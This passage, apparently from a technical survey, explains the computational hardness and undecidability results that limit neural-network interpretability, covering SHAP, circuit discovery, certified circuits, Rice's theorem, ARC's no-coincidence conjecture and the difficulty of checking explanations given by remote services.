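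The same kind of step makes SHAP values hard to compute for some ensembles of trees. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that exact SHAP values are fast to compute when the ensemble predicts a number, but hard when it chooses a class. A predicted number is a sum over trees, so its SHAP values are the sums of the trees' SHAP values. A classifier then applies a vote or a threshold, and its SHAP values can no longer be found by adding up those of the trees. For neural networks the computation is hard even with a single baseline example.

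The hardness results concern exact SHAP values, which few users need. Software often estimates the values by sampling instead. If the model's output is between 0 and 1, every change that SHAP averages is between −1 and 1, so an average of 10,000 randomly drawn changes has a standard error of at most 0.01, however many features there are. That is precise enough to distinguish −0.20 from −0.10 in the loan example, but not to rank two features whose values differ by 0.001.

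### Searching for circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extend this analysis from input features to the inside of the network. They treat each neuron of a multilayer network as a component, and ask how hard it is to find various sets of neurons:

- A sufficient circuit gives the same output as the network when it runs alone, with all other neurons switched off.
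- An ablation set changes the network's output when someone switches it off.
- A patching set makes the network respond to one input as it does to another, when its neurons receive the activity they have on that other input.
- A necessary circuit shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so switching it off disables all of them.

Each search has a local version, which concerns given inputs, and a global version, which concerns all possible inputs. The results in the table are for sets of limited size.

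| Search | Given inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation set | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Patching set | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Necessary circuit | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |

The first three local searches are in NP because we can check a proposed set by running the network on the given inputs. To check a global claim about a circuit, we have to check every input. Necessary circuits are hard to confirm even for one input, because we have to show that every sufficient circuit overlaps the proposed set.

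For sufficient circuits, the global search is harder than the local one, provided that NP and Σ₂ᵖ differ, as most computer scientists believe. Adolfi and colleagues conjecture the same for other searches, but the results in the table don't rule out that a global ablation or patching search might also be NP-complete. The difference matters in practice because a computer can efficiently translate any NP-complete search into a logical satisfiability problem (SAT), for which engineers have spent decades developing good software. No efficient translation into SAT exists for a Σ₂ᵖ-complete search unless the two classes are equal.

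Knowing how many sufficient circuits a network contains would help, because a rough search is likely to find one if there are many. But counting them is #P-complete even for a single input.

### Small circuits in shallow networks

An analyst might try to avoid these difficulties by studying a shallow network or looking only for small circuits. Whether this works depends on how the running time grows with circuit size. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time f(k) times a fixed power of n, where n is the size of the problem and k is a parameter expected to be small. The function f may grow very quickly, but the exponent of n cannot depend on k.

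Barceló and colleagues illustrate this with two NP-complete problems about networks of nodes and links. Finding k nodes that touch every link in a network of n nodes takes about 2ᵏ × n steps, or roughly a million for k = 10 and n = 1,000. Finding k nodes that are all linked to one another seems much harder. Nobody knows an algorithm of the required form, and trying every set of 10 nodes out of 1,000 means checking 2.6 × 10²³ candidates, as before. Problems at least as hard as this one, in the relevant sense, are called W[1]-hard.

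Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even if the parameters include the network's depth, its numbers of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and bias, and the size of the circuit. A small circuit can therefore be hard to find even in a shallow network with small weights. The parameters do not include the width of the layers, which can be very large even in a shallow network. Ablation and patching remain hard under similar restrictions. Finding a small sufficient set of input features is NP-hard even for a network with only one hidden layer.

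Depth can still make some difference. Under a conjecture about logical circuits of increasing depth, Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change that reverses a decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the weights have few enough digits. But the problem is already NP-hard for networks with a few layers.

Adolfi and colleagues also rule out fast algorithms that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest sufficient one. They rule out schemes that come within any percentage the user chooses, even if greater precision may take longer, as long as the running time stays polynomial. Tolerating occasional failure does not help either, whether the algorithm may be wrong on a small number of inputs, wrong with a small probability on each input, or always right but occasionally slow. The same results hold for ablation,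 patching and necessary circuits. All of them depend on standard conjectures.

These results do not cover every useful compromise. Proving that no scheme works for every percentage does not rule out a fast method that always finds a circuit at most twice the smallest size. The proofs also concern circuits that reproduce the network's output exactly, whereas an analyst may accept one that changes a loan estimate from 0.35 to 0.36. Adolfi and colleagues name approximation of the output as a subject for future work, but warn that continuous outputs do not necessarily make the problem easier.

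### Questions that stay easy

If we ask for less, the search can become fast. A quasi-minimal circuit gives the network's output on a given input and contains at least one known breaking point, a neuron without which the circuit fails. Adolfi and colleagues find such circuits by binary search, a procedure that Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) also write out in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. For a network with 1,000 neurons it works as follows:

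1. Put the neurons in some order. Removing none of them preserves the output, and we assume that removing all of them changes it.
2. Remove the first 500 and run the network. If the output stays the same, try removing the first 750 instead. If it changes, try the first 250.
3. Keep halving the gap between the last number that preserved the output and the last number that changed it. After at most 10 tests, the two are neighbours. For instance, removing the first 612 neurons preserves the output, but removing the first 613 changes it.
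4. Return the remaining 388 neurons as the circuit, with neuron 613 as its breaking point.

The method works no matter how irregular the effects of removal are, because the output is preserved at one end of the range and changed at the other, so it must switch somewhere in between. But its guarantee is weak. If the network always fails without the first neuron in the order, every test fails, and the procedure returns all 1,000 neurons with that one as the breaking point. It therefore helps to put the neurons that seem least important first, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using weights and gradients to guide the choice.

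They argue that popular methods for finding circuits succeed mainly at this easier task. One such method, by Conmy and colleagues, removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect on the output. It runs fast, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would help explain why experimenters often find circuits that have superfluous parts or fail on new inputs.

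Neurons that respond to a concept are also easy to find. Given one set of pictures with dogs and another without, we look for neurons whose activity reaches a threshold on every picture in the first set and on none in the second. With 1,000 neurons and 200 pictures, this takes 200 runs of the network and at most 200,000 comparisons. A neuron that responds to dogs may have no effect on the output, but we can check that quickly too.

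The third easy case is a robustness check on a small set of neurons. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether removing any combination of neurons from a suspect set of 20 would change the output for one input. There are 1,048,576 combinations, and a computer can test them all even if the whole network is very large. The number of combinations doubles with each additional neuron, so a set of 50 would have more than 10¹⁵. The analyst can extend the guarantee to all inputs only if the number of input features is also small.

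### From the worst case to trained networks

All these hardness results concern the worst case. The proofs encode hard computational problems in the weights of a network, and training on loan applications may never produce a network of that kind. Barceló and colleagues list this as a limitation of their analysis and call for measures that better describe how hard models are to interpret in practice.

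The results also assume that P differs from NP, which was still unproven in late November 2026. RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie* reports that most computer scientists expect the two to differ. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published independent proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about computations with polynomials. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this does not imply that P differs from NP, though the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said he felt for the first time that a proof of that might not be far off.

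Another AI result, however, could weaken the support for the hardness proofs about small circuits, which assume that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. Twyman, in *Another AI Breakthrough*, reports that an AI has produced an algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, with a proof checked in Lean. The algorithm would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how slow every such algorithm must be, and the researchers who proposed the hypothesis are leading a review of the result. The new algorithm's running time still grows enormously, and whether P equals NP remains open. But the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies the assumption used in the hardness proofs, so if the hypothesis is false, that assumption has to rest on other evidence.

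If P equaled NP, the Σ₂ᵖ searches could also be done in polynomial time, but they might still be impractical. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but would be useless for a network of 1,000 neurons.

Problems that are hard in the worst case can still be solvable in practice. Engineers routinely solve large NP-complete problems when they schedule flights or check chip designs, because the cases that arise in practice have structure that good software can exploit. Trained networks may have such structure too. For example, if a network had many interchangeable circuits for the same behaviour, a search would have many chances to find one.

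Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may be easier to explain than the worst case, but reply that the evidence so far is against it. They cite experiments in which existing methods found circuits that were unfaithful, larger than necessary or inconsistent with one another. These results are a reason not to assume that trained networks are easy, but they don't show that the networks are hard. The methods mostly take quick, approximate steps, and a better solver might succeed on the same networks. Adolfi and colleagues also suggest that worst-case analysis gives a lower bound on the difficulty in practice. The theorems imply no such bound, since a typical network could be far easier than the hardest one. Researchers have to run exact methods on trained networks to find out how hard they are to explain.

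### Circuits with a certificate

Hadad and colleagues have begun to do this for small image networks. They use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a region. To compare a circuit with the full network, they connect both to the same input and use the verifier to check whether their outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance. The region includes every picture close enough to one of three chosen pictures, so it contains infinitely many inputs.

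The search starts with the whole network and tries removing each component in turn, leaving a component out only if the verifier certifies the remaining circuit. Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same search using ordinary tests on only the three pictures. The components are neurons in the MNIST network and filters (small pattern detectors) in the others. Sizes and times are averages.

| Task | Components | Circuit size, tested / certified | Tested circuits that hold in the whole region | Time, tested / certified |
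|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s / 3 min |
| Digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 s / 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 s / 17 min |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 s / 50 min |

All the certified circuits hold throughout the region because the search rejects any circuit that the verifier cannot certify. The guarantee adds only one to three components on average. Without certification, most circuits that match the network on three pictures fail on some nearby picture.

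A second experiment varied the activity outside the circuit instead of the input. Circuits found by setting that activity to zero or to its average held up in only 33 to 63 per cent of cases when the activity could take other values the network might produce. The certified circuits again held up in every case, and took up to 90 minutes to find.

A certificate of faithfulness does not show that a circuit is as small as possible. Hadad and colleagues give an example in which a rule combines the outputs of a circuit's parts and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose part A outputs y, while B and C both output x. The three parts together give y, because the two copies of x cancel. Removing any one part changes the result, so all three seem essential. But A alone also gives y. An analyst who removes parts one at a time would never discover that B and C can both be removed.

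This problem does not arise if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. One pass of the search then ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without making it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that their certificates have this property under certain conditions. One condition is that activity from different parts of the network can be combined freely. This is a demanding assumption because activity in later layers normally depends on activity in earlier ones.

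Even then, a completely different circuit might be smaller. To find the smallest, they look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If the blocking sets are {A}, {B, C} and {C, D}, the circuit needs at least two components, and {A, C} is the only candidate of that size. Finding the smallest selection that includes a member of every blocking set is NP-complete, but existing solvers often do it quickly.

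For the MNIST network, the researchers searched for blocking sets among the 4,991 possible sets of at most three neurons. The smallest selection gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In some of the 50 cases they tried, the one-pass search had already found a circuit of exactly that size, which proves that no smaller one exists. So exact answers can sometimes be found for trained networks, though this one has only 31 neurons.

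For larger networks, the certificates are the main obstacle. The CIFAR-10 network has about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible circuits, but one pass of the search needs only 72 certificates, which take about 41 seconds each on average. Proving a certificate is itself NP-hard in general, and the researchers stopped the verifier after 45 seconds per query. Verifiers can now handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are still very hard to verify.

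## Undecidable questions, and behaviour that may have no short reason

A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. More computing time does not help with such a question, whereas a verifier that runs out of time on a large network might succeed on a faster computer. Several researchers have used Rice's theorem, an undecidability result that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, to argue that nobody can check in general how neural networks or intelligent machines will behave. But the theorem applies only to systems with no fixed limit on their memory or input, and most trained networks have such a limit.

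### From the halting problem to Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide whether a program ever stops when it runs on a particular input. Suppose a program tests the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It runs forever if Goldbach's conjecture is true and stops if it is false. An algorithm for the halting problem would therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture and many other conjectures.

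No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program stops on a given input. Suppose a program H could solve it. We could then write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own code as input. If H outputs "it stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "it runs forever", D stops. When we run D on its own code, D does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D.

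Rice's theorem extends this result to almost every question about what programs compute. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, state it for properties that meet two conditions:

- The property is extensional, which means that it depends only on the function a program computes. Two programs that compute the same function either both have the property or both lack it.
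- The property is nontrivial, which means that some programs have it and others do not.

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property. To see why, suppose the bank had a checker that could take any loan program and decide whether it ever approves anyone. We could use it to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program p and any input x.
2. Write a loan program q that first runs p on x, ignores the result, and then approves the applicant.
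3. If p stops on x, q approves everyone. If p never stops, q never reaches the approval step and approves nobody.
4. Give q to the checker. Its answer reveals whether p stops on x.

The same construction works for every other nontrivial extensional property. If programs that never produce an output lack the property, we replace the approval step with a program that has it. If they have the property, we replace that step with a program that lacks it.

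Running time is not an extensional property, because two programs can compute the same function at different speeds. Most questions in mechanistic interpretability are not about extensional properties either, since two networks can compute the same function through different internal steps. Rice's theorem does not cover these questions, although some of them are undecidable for other reasons.

### Brains, recurrent networks and intelligent machines

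*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) starts from the idea that someone who understands a system should be able to fix it. Its systems consist of connected nodes that each store a value and update it at every time step. An intervention changes what one node computes at one time step. Reverse-engineering a system means producing a program that takes a desired behaviour and returns the smallest set of interventions that achieves it.

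No algorithm can find, for every system, the smallest set of interventions that makes it behave as desired. That set is empty exactly when the system already behaves as desired, so an algorithm that always found it could also decide whether any given system has a given behaviour, which Rice's theorem rules out. Settling for an approximation does not help, because no algorithm can decide for every system whether its outputs stay within, say, a factor of two of a given function.

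The proof requires nodes that can store infinitely many different values, such as fractions of any precision. The digits of a single number can then serve as unlimited memory. If each node can store only finitely many values, the whole system has finitely many states, and Gurushankar and Grover point out that the problem becomes decidable. For example, 1,000 nodes with 32 bits each have at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰ states between them. If such a system runs for more steps than that without new input, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. In principle, we can find out everything it will ever do by watching it for long enough.

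Even with unlimited precision, particular systems can be easy to reverse-engineer. One example is a square grid of nodes that passes a message along its diagonal. Redirecting the message at row 300, column 300 and passing it straight along that column is enough to send it to row 700, column 300. For a grid of a million nodes, a very short program can find such a path to any destination.

Dantsin and Wolpert prove a version of Rice's theorem for recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed earlier results back into the computation. Under their definition, such a network has unlimited memory registers, calculates with exact fractions and may run forever. No algorithm can decide for every such network whether it is robust against small changes in its input. The same is true of any other property that depends only on the network's input-output behaviour and that some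 networks have and others lack.

However, besides multiplying vectors by matrices and applying ReLU, these machines can add 1 to a register, subtract 1 from it and jump to another instruction. Those last three operations alone are enough to run any program, and the proof relies on them, so it would also work without the neural network operations. Gurushankar and Grover avoid such instructions by using Siegelmann and Sontag's earlier result that neural networks alone can run any program if their numbers have unlimited precision.

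Other papers apply the theorem to AI systems in general. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines a universal alignment verifier as an algorithm that decides whether any given program behaves safely, and argues that none exists. A single violation on any input makes a program unsafe under its definition. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues argued similarly that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent.

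Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, finds a mistake in the argument about intelligence. Fox suggests that people would hardly call ChatGPT intelligent if it took a year to answer each question. If intelligence requires a certain speed, it is not extensional, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. Fox concludes that nobody has yet proved whether the intelligence of an arbitrary machine is decidable, partly because there is no exact definition of intelligence.

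A speed requirement does not make a question decidable, though. For any program p and input x, we can write a loan program that runs p on x for as many steps as the application has characters, then approves the applicant if p has stopped and refuses otherwise. This program always answers promptly, but if applications can be any length, it approves someone exactly when p eventually stops on x. So no algorithm can decide, for every prompt program, whether it ever approves anyone. Fox's objection shows that one proof fails, but a different proof might still reach the same conclusion.

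### Networks with a fixed input size

A loan model usually takes a fixed number of inputs, each with a fixed number of digits. If it takes 100 yes-or-no answers, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible applications. An algorithm can run the network on each of them, list the decisions, and then use the list to answer any question about the function the network computes, so Rice's theorem does not apply to such networks.

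Checking the list at a billion applications per second would take about 40 trillion years. The obstacle is therefore computing time, as with NP-hard problems, but the time needed depends on the method. The verifiers that certify circuits in small image networks cover whole regions of inputs without listing each input. A better algorithm may make a finite question practical to answer.

Language models with a maximum prompt length are finite in the same sense. With 100,000 possible word pieces and a limit of 1,000 per prompt, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of the maximum length. Nobody could list a model's answers to all of them, but no theorem about undecidability prevents an auditor from finding a way to settle a particular question without that list.

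### Systems that can run without limit

Some questions about a model's behaviour can become undecidable if the model can write notes, reread them and continue without a time limit. Suppose an AI agent has unlimited storage and reliably runs any program a user gives it. A user tells it to run a program and delete a folder when the program finishes. The agent will delete the folder only if the program stops. Therefore, no algorithm can predict for every such task whether the agent will delete the folder, even if researchers understand the model inside the agent perfectly.

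Every physical computer has limited storage, so the agent is strictly speaking a finite system too. But one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, too many to wait for the system to repeat one. A time limit is more useful to an auditor. If the operator stops every task after an hour, the auditor can find out what the agent will do on a particular task by running an isolated copy for an hour. Each run covers only one task, though, and the auditor cannot test them all.

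As Fox stresses, Rice's theorem does not rule out answering the question for a particular program. For example, a program without loops always stops, and a loan program with no approval instruction never approves anyone. A checker can recognise cases like these and answer "don't know" about the rest. Rice's theorem implies that a checker that is never wrong must sometimes answer "don't know", but it does not determine how often.

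Engineers can also choose to build systems that a checker can handle. Dantsin and Wolpert compare this to software verification, where programmers have produced verified programs despite Rice's theorem. Suppose the bank adds a final step that refuses any applicant whose credit score is below 500. We can then prove, without knowing anything about the network, that the combined system never approves such an applicant. The proof does not explain the network's other decisions, but it gives an auditor the guarantee that the theorem might seem to rule out.

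### Is a network's computation irreversible?

Some arguments use the word "undecidable" more loosely. On the website of Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine, Walid Saba presents a short argument that nobody can ever explain a deep neural network. It has three premises:

- There can be no explanation without semantics, that is, without an account of what the parts of the system stand for. Saba takes this from a 2020 paper by Browne and Swift.
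- There can be no semantics without invertible composition, which means that one can get back from a whole to the parts that produced it.
- Composition in deep networks is irreversible.

Saba attributes the claims about composition to a 1988 article by Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argued that neural networks cannot model systematic thought. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise.

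The demand for semantics has some merit. "Hidden neuron 41435 had an activation of 0.32" explains nothing until someone finds out what the neuron responds to. But explanations in terms of inputs do not require interpreting the hidden neurons. "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan" uses words that the applicant already understands. Such a statement does not reveal how the algorithm works, as Saba objects, but an applicant may not need to know that.

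The best case for invertible composition comes from language and arithmetic. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same words, so a system that kept only a mixture of the words could not tell who loves whom. Likewise, the formula (3 + 4) × 2 shows how the parts produce 14, but the number 14 could also come from 10 + 4. The number is equally ambiguous when a symbolic program computes it, and we can explain the result because somebody kept the formula. A logical AND also has a clear meaning, even though three different pairs of inputs produce an output of 0.

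Irreversibility is easy to demonstrate for a single neuron. In Saba's example, a ReLU neuron with inputs x₁ and x₂ and weights w₁ and w₂ outputs 0.87. Infinitely many combinations of these four numbers give that output. An output of 0 loses even more information, because every negative sum produces it.

An analyst with access to the network can read the weights, which training has fixed, and record the inputs to every neuron while the network runs. If the weights are 0.5 and 0.3 and the recorded inputs are 1.2 and 0.9, the first input contributed 0.60 and the second 0.27, so the analyst does not have to work backwards from their sum, 0.87. If nobody recorded the inputs at the time, the analyst can run the network again on the same application.

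The argument relies on two meanings of "irreversible", and neither makes both of its premises about composition true. If the word means that the output alone does not determine the parts, networks are irreversible, but so is ordinary arithmetic, which we can explain. If it means that nobody can recover the parts even with a full record of the computation, such a system might well be impossible to explain, but neural networks are not irreversible in that sense.

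Saba also calls the decomposition of a neuron's output "undecidable" because there are infinitely many ways to do it. But a problem can have infinitely many solutions and still be solvable by an algorithm. The equation x + y = 5 has infinitely many solutions, and a simple algorithm can check any proposed one or describe them all. Rice's theorem therefore does not support this argument.

Even a complete record of a network's activity is only a long list of numbers, which might not stand for anything people would recognise. Saba accepts that groups of hidden units usually represent some noticeable feature, such as a cat's whiskers. Researchers have to find out by experiment how much of a network they can interpret this way.

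### A reason for every outrageous coincidence

Some behaviour may also have no reason beyond the fact that the calculation happens to come out that way. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed the opposite as an informal principle, that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits of π instead of the expected 10 per cent, most mathematicians would be sure that something explained the excess, even if they could not prove it.

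The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Eric Neyman, 2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible logic circuits. A logic circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple gates such as AND and NOT, not the part of a neural network that interpretability researchers call a circuit. The circuits in the conjecture map 3n bits to 3n bits, and they are reversible because different inputs always give different outputs.

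Call an input a hit if it ends in n zeros and its output also ends in n zeros. The surprising property is that a logic circuit has no hits at all. For n = 10, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs that end in ten zeros. If the logic circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of all 30-bit strings, each of these inputs is a hit with probability 1/1,024. We should expect about 1,024 hits, and the chance of none is

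(1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ ≈ e⁻¹⁰²⁴,

or about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Some logic circuits nevertheless have no hits. For example, if a logic circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in ten zeros gives an output that ends in ten ones. "It flips every bit" is a short reason, and a computer can check it quickly by looking at the gates. The conjecture is that something similar is true of every logic circuit without hits. More exactly, there is a fast checker that takes a logic circuit together with a piece of text and meets two conditions:

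- For every logic circuit without hits, some text makes the checker accept. The length of the text is at most a fixed power of the size of the logic circuit.
- For 99 per cent of random logic circuits, no text makes the checker accept.

The checker may sometimes accept a logic circuit that has hits, so the text does not have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit with n = 10 leaves the first ten bits alone and scrambles the other twenty without any recognisable pattern. Whether an input is a hit then depends only on its middle ten bits. The million inputs therefore give only 1,024 separate chances of a hit, each with probability 1/1,024, and the chance of no hits rises to about 37 per cent. The text "It leaves the first ten bits alone" makes the absence of hits unsurprising. The checker has to accept this reason for the circuits that have no hits, so it will probably also accept it for similar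 circuits that have hits.

### How unlikely is outrageous?

Whether an event with a probability of 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ calls for a reason also depends on how many chances there were for something that unlikely to happen. Jacob Hilton, another researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of statements that take 10 bits to write down, each with a 1 per cent chance of being true. There are 1,024 such statements, so about ten would be expected to be true by chance, and there need be no reason why those ten are true.

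We can apply this test to the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center suggests random logic circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate takes three bits and can be any of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions of three bits. The possible gates and wirings give these approximate figures:

| | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs that end in n zeros | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Expected hits | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
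| Chance of no hits | 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ | 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰ |
| Ways to build a logic circuit | 10⁷⁸⁰⁰ | 10⁶⁹⁶⁰⁰ |
| Ways that should have no hits by luck | 10⁷⁴⁰⁰ | None |

At n = 10 there are so many possible logic circuits that a vast number of them should have no hits purely by chance. At n = 20 this coincidence is so unlikely that we should not expect even one circuit to have no hits by chance. As n grows further, the odds against the coincidence grow faster than the number of circuits. The conjecture is therefore plausible only for large n, where testing every input is also no longer possible.

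### What a proof or a refutation would mean

Deciding whether a logic circuit has no hits is a coNP problem, because a single hit is enough to refute the claim, and it is as hard as any problem in that class. To show this, take any logical formula and build a reversible logic circuit that leaves its last n bits alone when the formula is true and flips them when it is false. The logic circuit has no hits exactly when the formula is never true. (A footnote in the Alignment Research Center's post mistakenly has "satisfiable" here, where the construction gives "unsatisfiable".)

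If the checker had to reject every logic circuit that has hits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. The conjecture is much weaker because it allows mistakes on 1 per cent of random logic circuits. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) argues that this difference is smaller than it looks, because with one additional assumption the conjecture implies versions of itself that permit an arbitrarily small share of mistakes. That might make the conjecture harder to believe, but it does not refute it, because the checker may take much longer as the permitted share shrinks.

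Conversely, if NP equalled coNP, the conjecture would be true, because an exact checker would exist and logic circuits without hits are rare. A refutation would therefore prove that NP differs from coNP, and hence that P differs from NP. Neither had been proved by late November 2026, so nobody had refuted the conjecture outright. Somebody could still refute it under an additional assumption, such as one from cryptography.

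The Alignment Research Center expects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A proof would have to rule out that some large logic circuit has no hits by pure luck, which is extremely unlikely but perhaps impossible to exclude. Researchers might still find a particular checker that seems to work and use it without a proof.

The center cares about the conjecture because a trained neural network also has a very surprising property, which is that it makes far fewer errors on its training data than a random network would. Its researchers want to find the reason inside the network and use it to estimate the risk of rare failures. A computer must be able to use the reason, but people need not understand it. If the conjecture turned out to be false, the center might lose confidence that neural networks are explainable in this sense and change its research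 direction.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, expect that a refutation of the conjecture would be evidence that inscrutable logic circuits can be common, including inside AI models. But a refutation would prove less than that. The conjecture is false if every fast checker that rejects 99 per cent of random logic circuits also rejects at least one logic circuit without hits at each of infinitely many sizes. Those wrongly rejected circuits could be extremely rare and look nothing like a trained network.

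Even a proof would cover only one property of one kind of logic circuit. A short reason may also exist without any fast way to find it, just as a small circuit in a neural network can be easy to check but hard to find. "Short" here allows a length up to any fixed power of the circuit's size, which could be far too long in practice, although the center believes that a length almost proportional to the size is enough.

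### Random neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson want a version of the conjecture that is closer to AI. They first determine when a wide neural network with random weights behaves like a random function, because the properties of a network that doesn't might not be surprising. Ignoring small corrections that shrink as the network gets wider, they find that the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, is nonlinear and averages 0 over the standard normal distribution.

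The S-shaped function tanh meets this condition, but ReLU does not, because its average is about 0.40. If two inputs are uncorrelated, one further layer of ReLU units gives them a correlation of about 0.32, and additional layers bring it closer to 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore treats almost all inputs alike. Subtracting 0.40 from every unit's output solves the problem.

Their conjecture concerns random tanh networks with n inputs, each +1 or −1, and n outputs. The supposedly surprising property is that no input makes all the outputs negative. Under the conjecture, a fast checker again exists that accepts every network with this property when given the right text, and rejects 99 per cent of random networks whatever text it is given. Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true.

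As written, however, the property is common. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of such inputs is 1. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37 per cent of random networks have no such input. A checker that accepts all of these networks cannot also reject 99 per cent of random networks. The conjecture therefore seems to fail for a reason unrelated to explanations.

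Considering only half of the outputs easily fixes the problem. With 20 inputs and 10 outputs, there are again about a million cases and 1,024 expected hits. The Alignment Research Center is similarly willing to revise its own version if someone finds a trick that makes it trivial. Hilton adds that the center would have to abandon the conjecture if random logic circuits turned out to commonly have no hits.

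### From checking to estimating

Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a hypothesis from the center's more recent research on estimation, called the Matching Sampling Principle. It holds that for every network architecture, some method of estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights is at least as good as running the network on samples. The principle only has to hold on average over random networks, so it tolerates individual exceptions, unlike the no-coincidence conjecture.

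Such estimates would be most useful for rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a million, a test on 10,000 random inputs will miss the failure 99 per cent of the time. An estimate based on the weights does not require a failure to appear in testing. The center's researchers already have an algorithm that estimates the average output of wide random networks more efficiently than sampling does.

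Trained networks contain structure that random ones lack. Winer hopes to detect this structure as training adds it and pass it to the estimator as advice, much like the text that accompanies a logic circuit in the conjecture. The estimator would then calculate how often the model is likely to cause a catastrophe, and developers would train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. Winer acknowledges that the center has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" estimates it wants. Roughly, they should never rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

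The plan still depends on the belief that trained networks behave as they do for reasons that a computer can find and use. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director calls the search for mechanistic explanations an ambitious bet and makes it the main focus for the following six months.

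## What outsiders can check, and what the law asks for

An applicant who is refused a loan gets the explanation from the bank and usually has no access to the model. Even if the bank can easily find a short and faithful explanation, it may prefer to give a different one. Two theorems show that an applicant, or a group of applicants who share what they were told, can do little to check the bank's explanations. Some researchers also argue that laws on explaining AI decisions require something mathematically impossible. Whether they are right depends on what those laws say.

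### A single explanation from a remote service

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem* that someone who receives a single explanation from a remote service cannot tell whether it gives the true reason. They compare the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but will not admit it, and may blame their shoes instead.

The proof places the strictest possible requirements on a dishonest service, which must explain every decision in a way that fits both the user's data and the outcome. Suppose a bank secretly refuses foreign nationals. It tells one of them that it refuses anyone with a credit score under 620 and debts above 40 per cent of income. The applicant has a score of 600 and debts of 45 per cent, so the explanation fits. To expose it, the applicant would have to know how the bank treats other people with similar figures. For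 any single decision, some rule that uses only permitted features gives the same result, so the service can always give an innocent explanation.

The argument applies equally to a three-line rule or a human loan officer, because it doesn't depend on the model being complex. The theorem limits what the recipient can verify, but the bank may still know the true reason.

Outsiders can, in principle, detect a false explanation by comparing decisions. If nationality affects the decisions, there must be two possible applicants who differ only in nationality and get different results, and a rule that ignores nationality cannot be right about both. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *"Explainable AI" doesn't work for online services*, reports that Le Merrer and Trédan call such cases incoherent pairs, and that finding one is close to impossible when the algorithm uses hundreds of variables. Le Merrer and Trédan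 simulated the search with a neural network and German credit data, and found that users would be unlikely to succeed.

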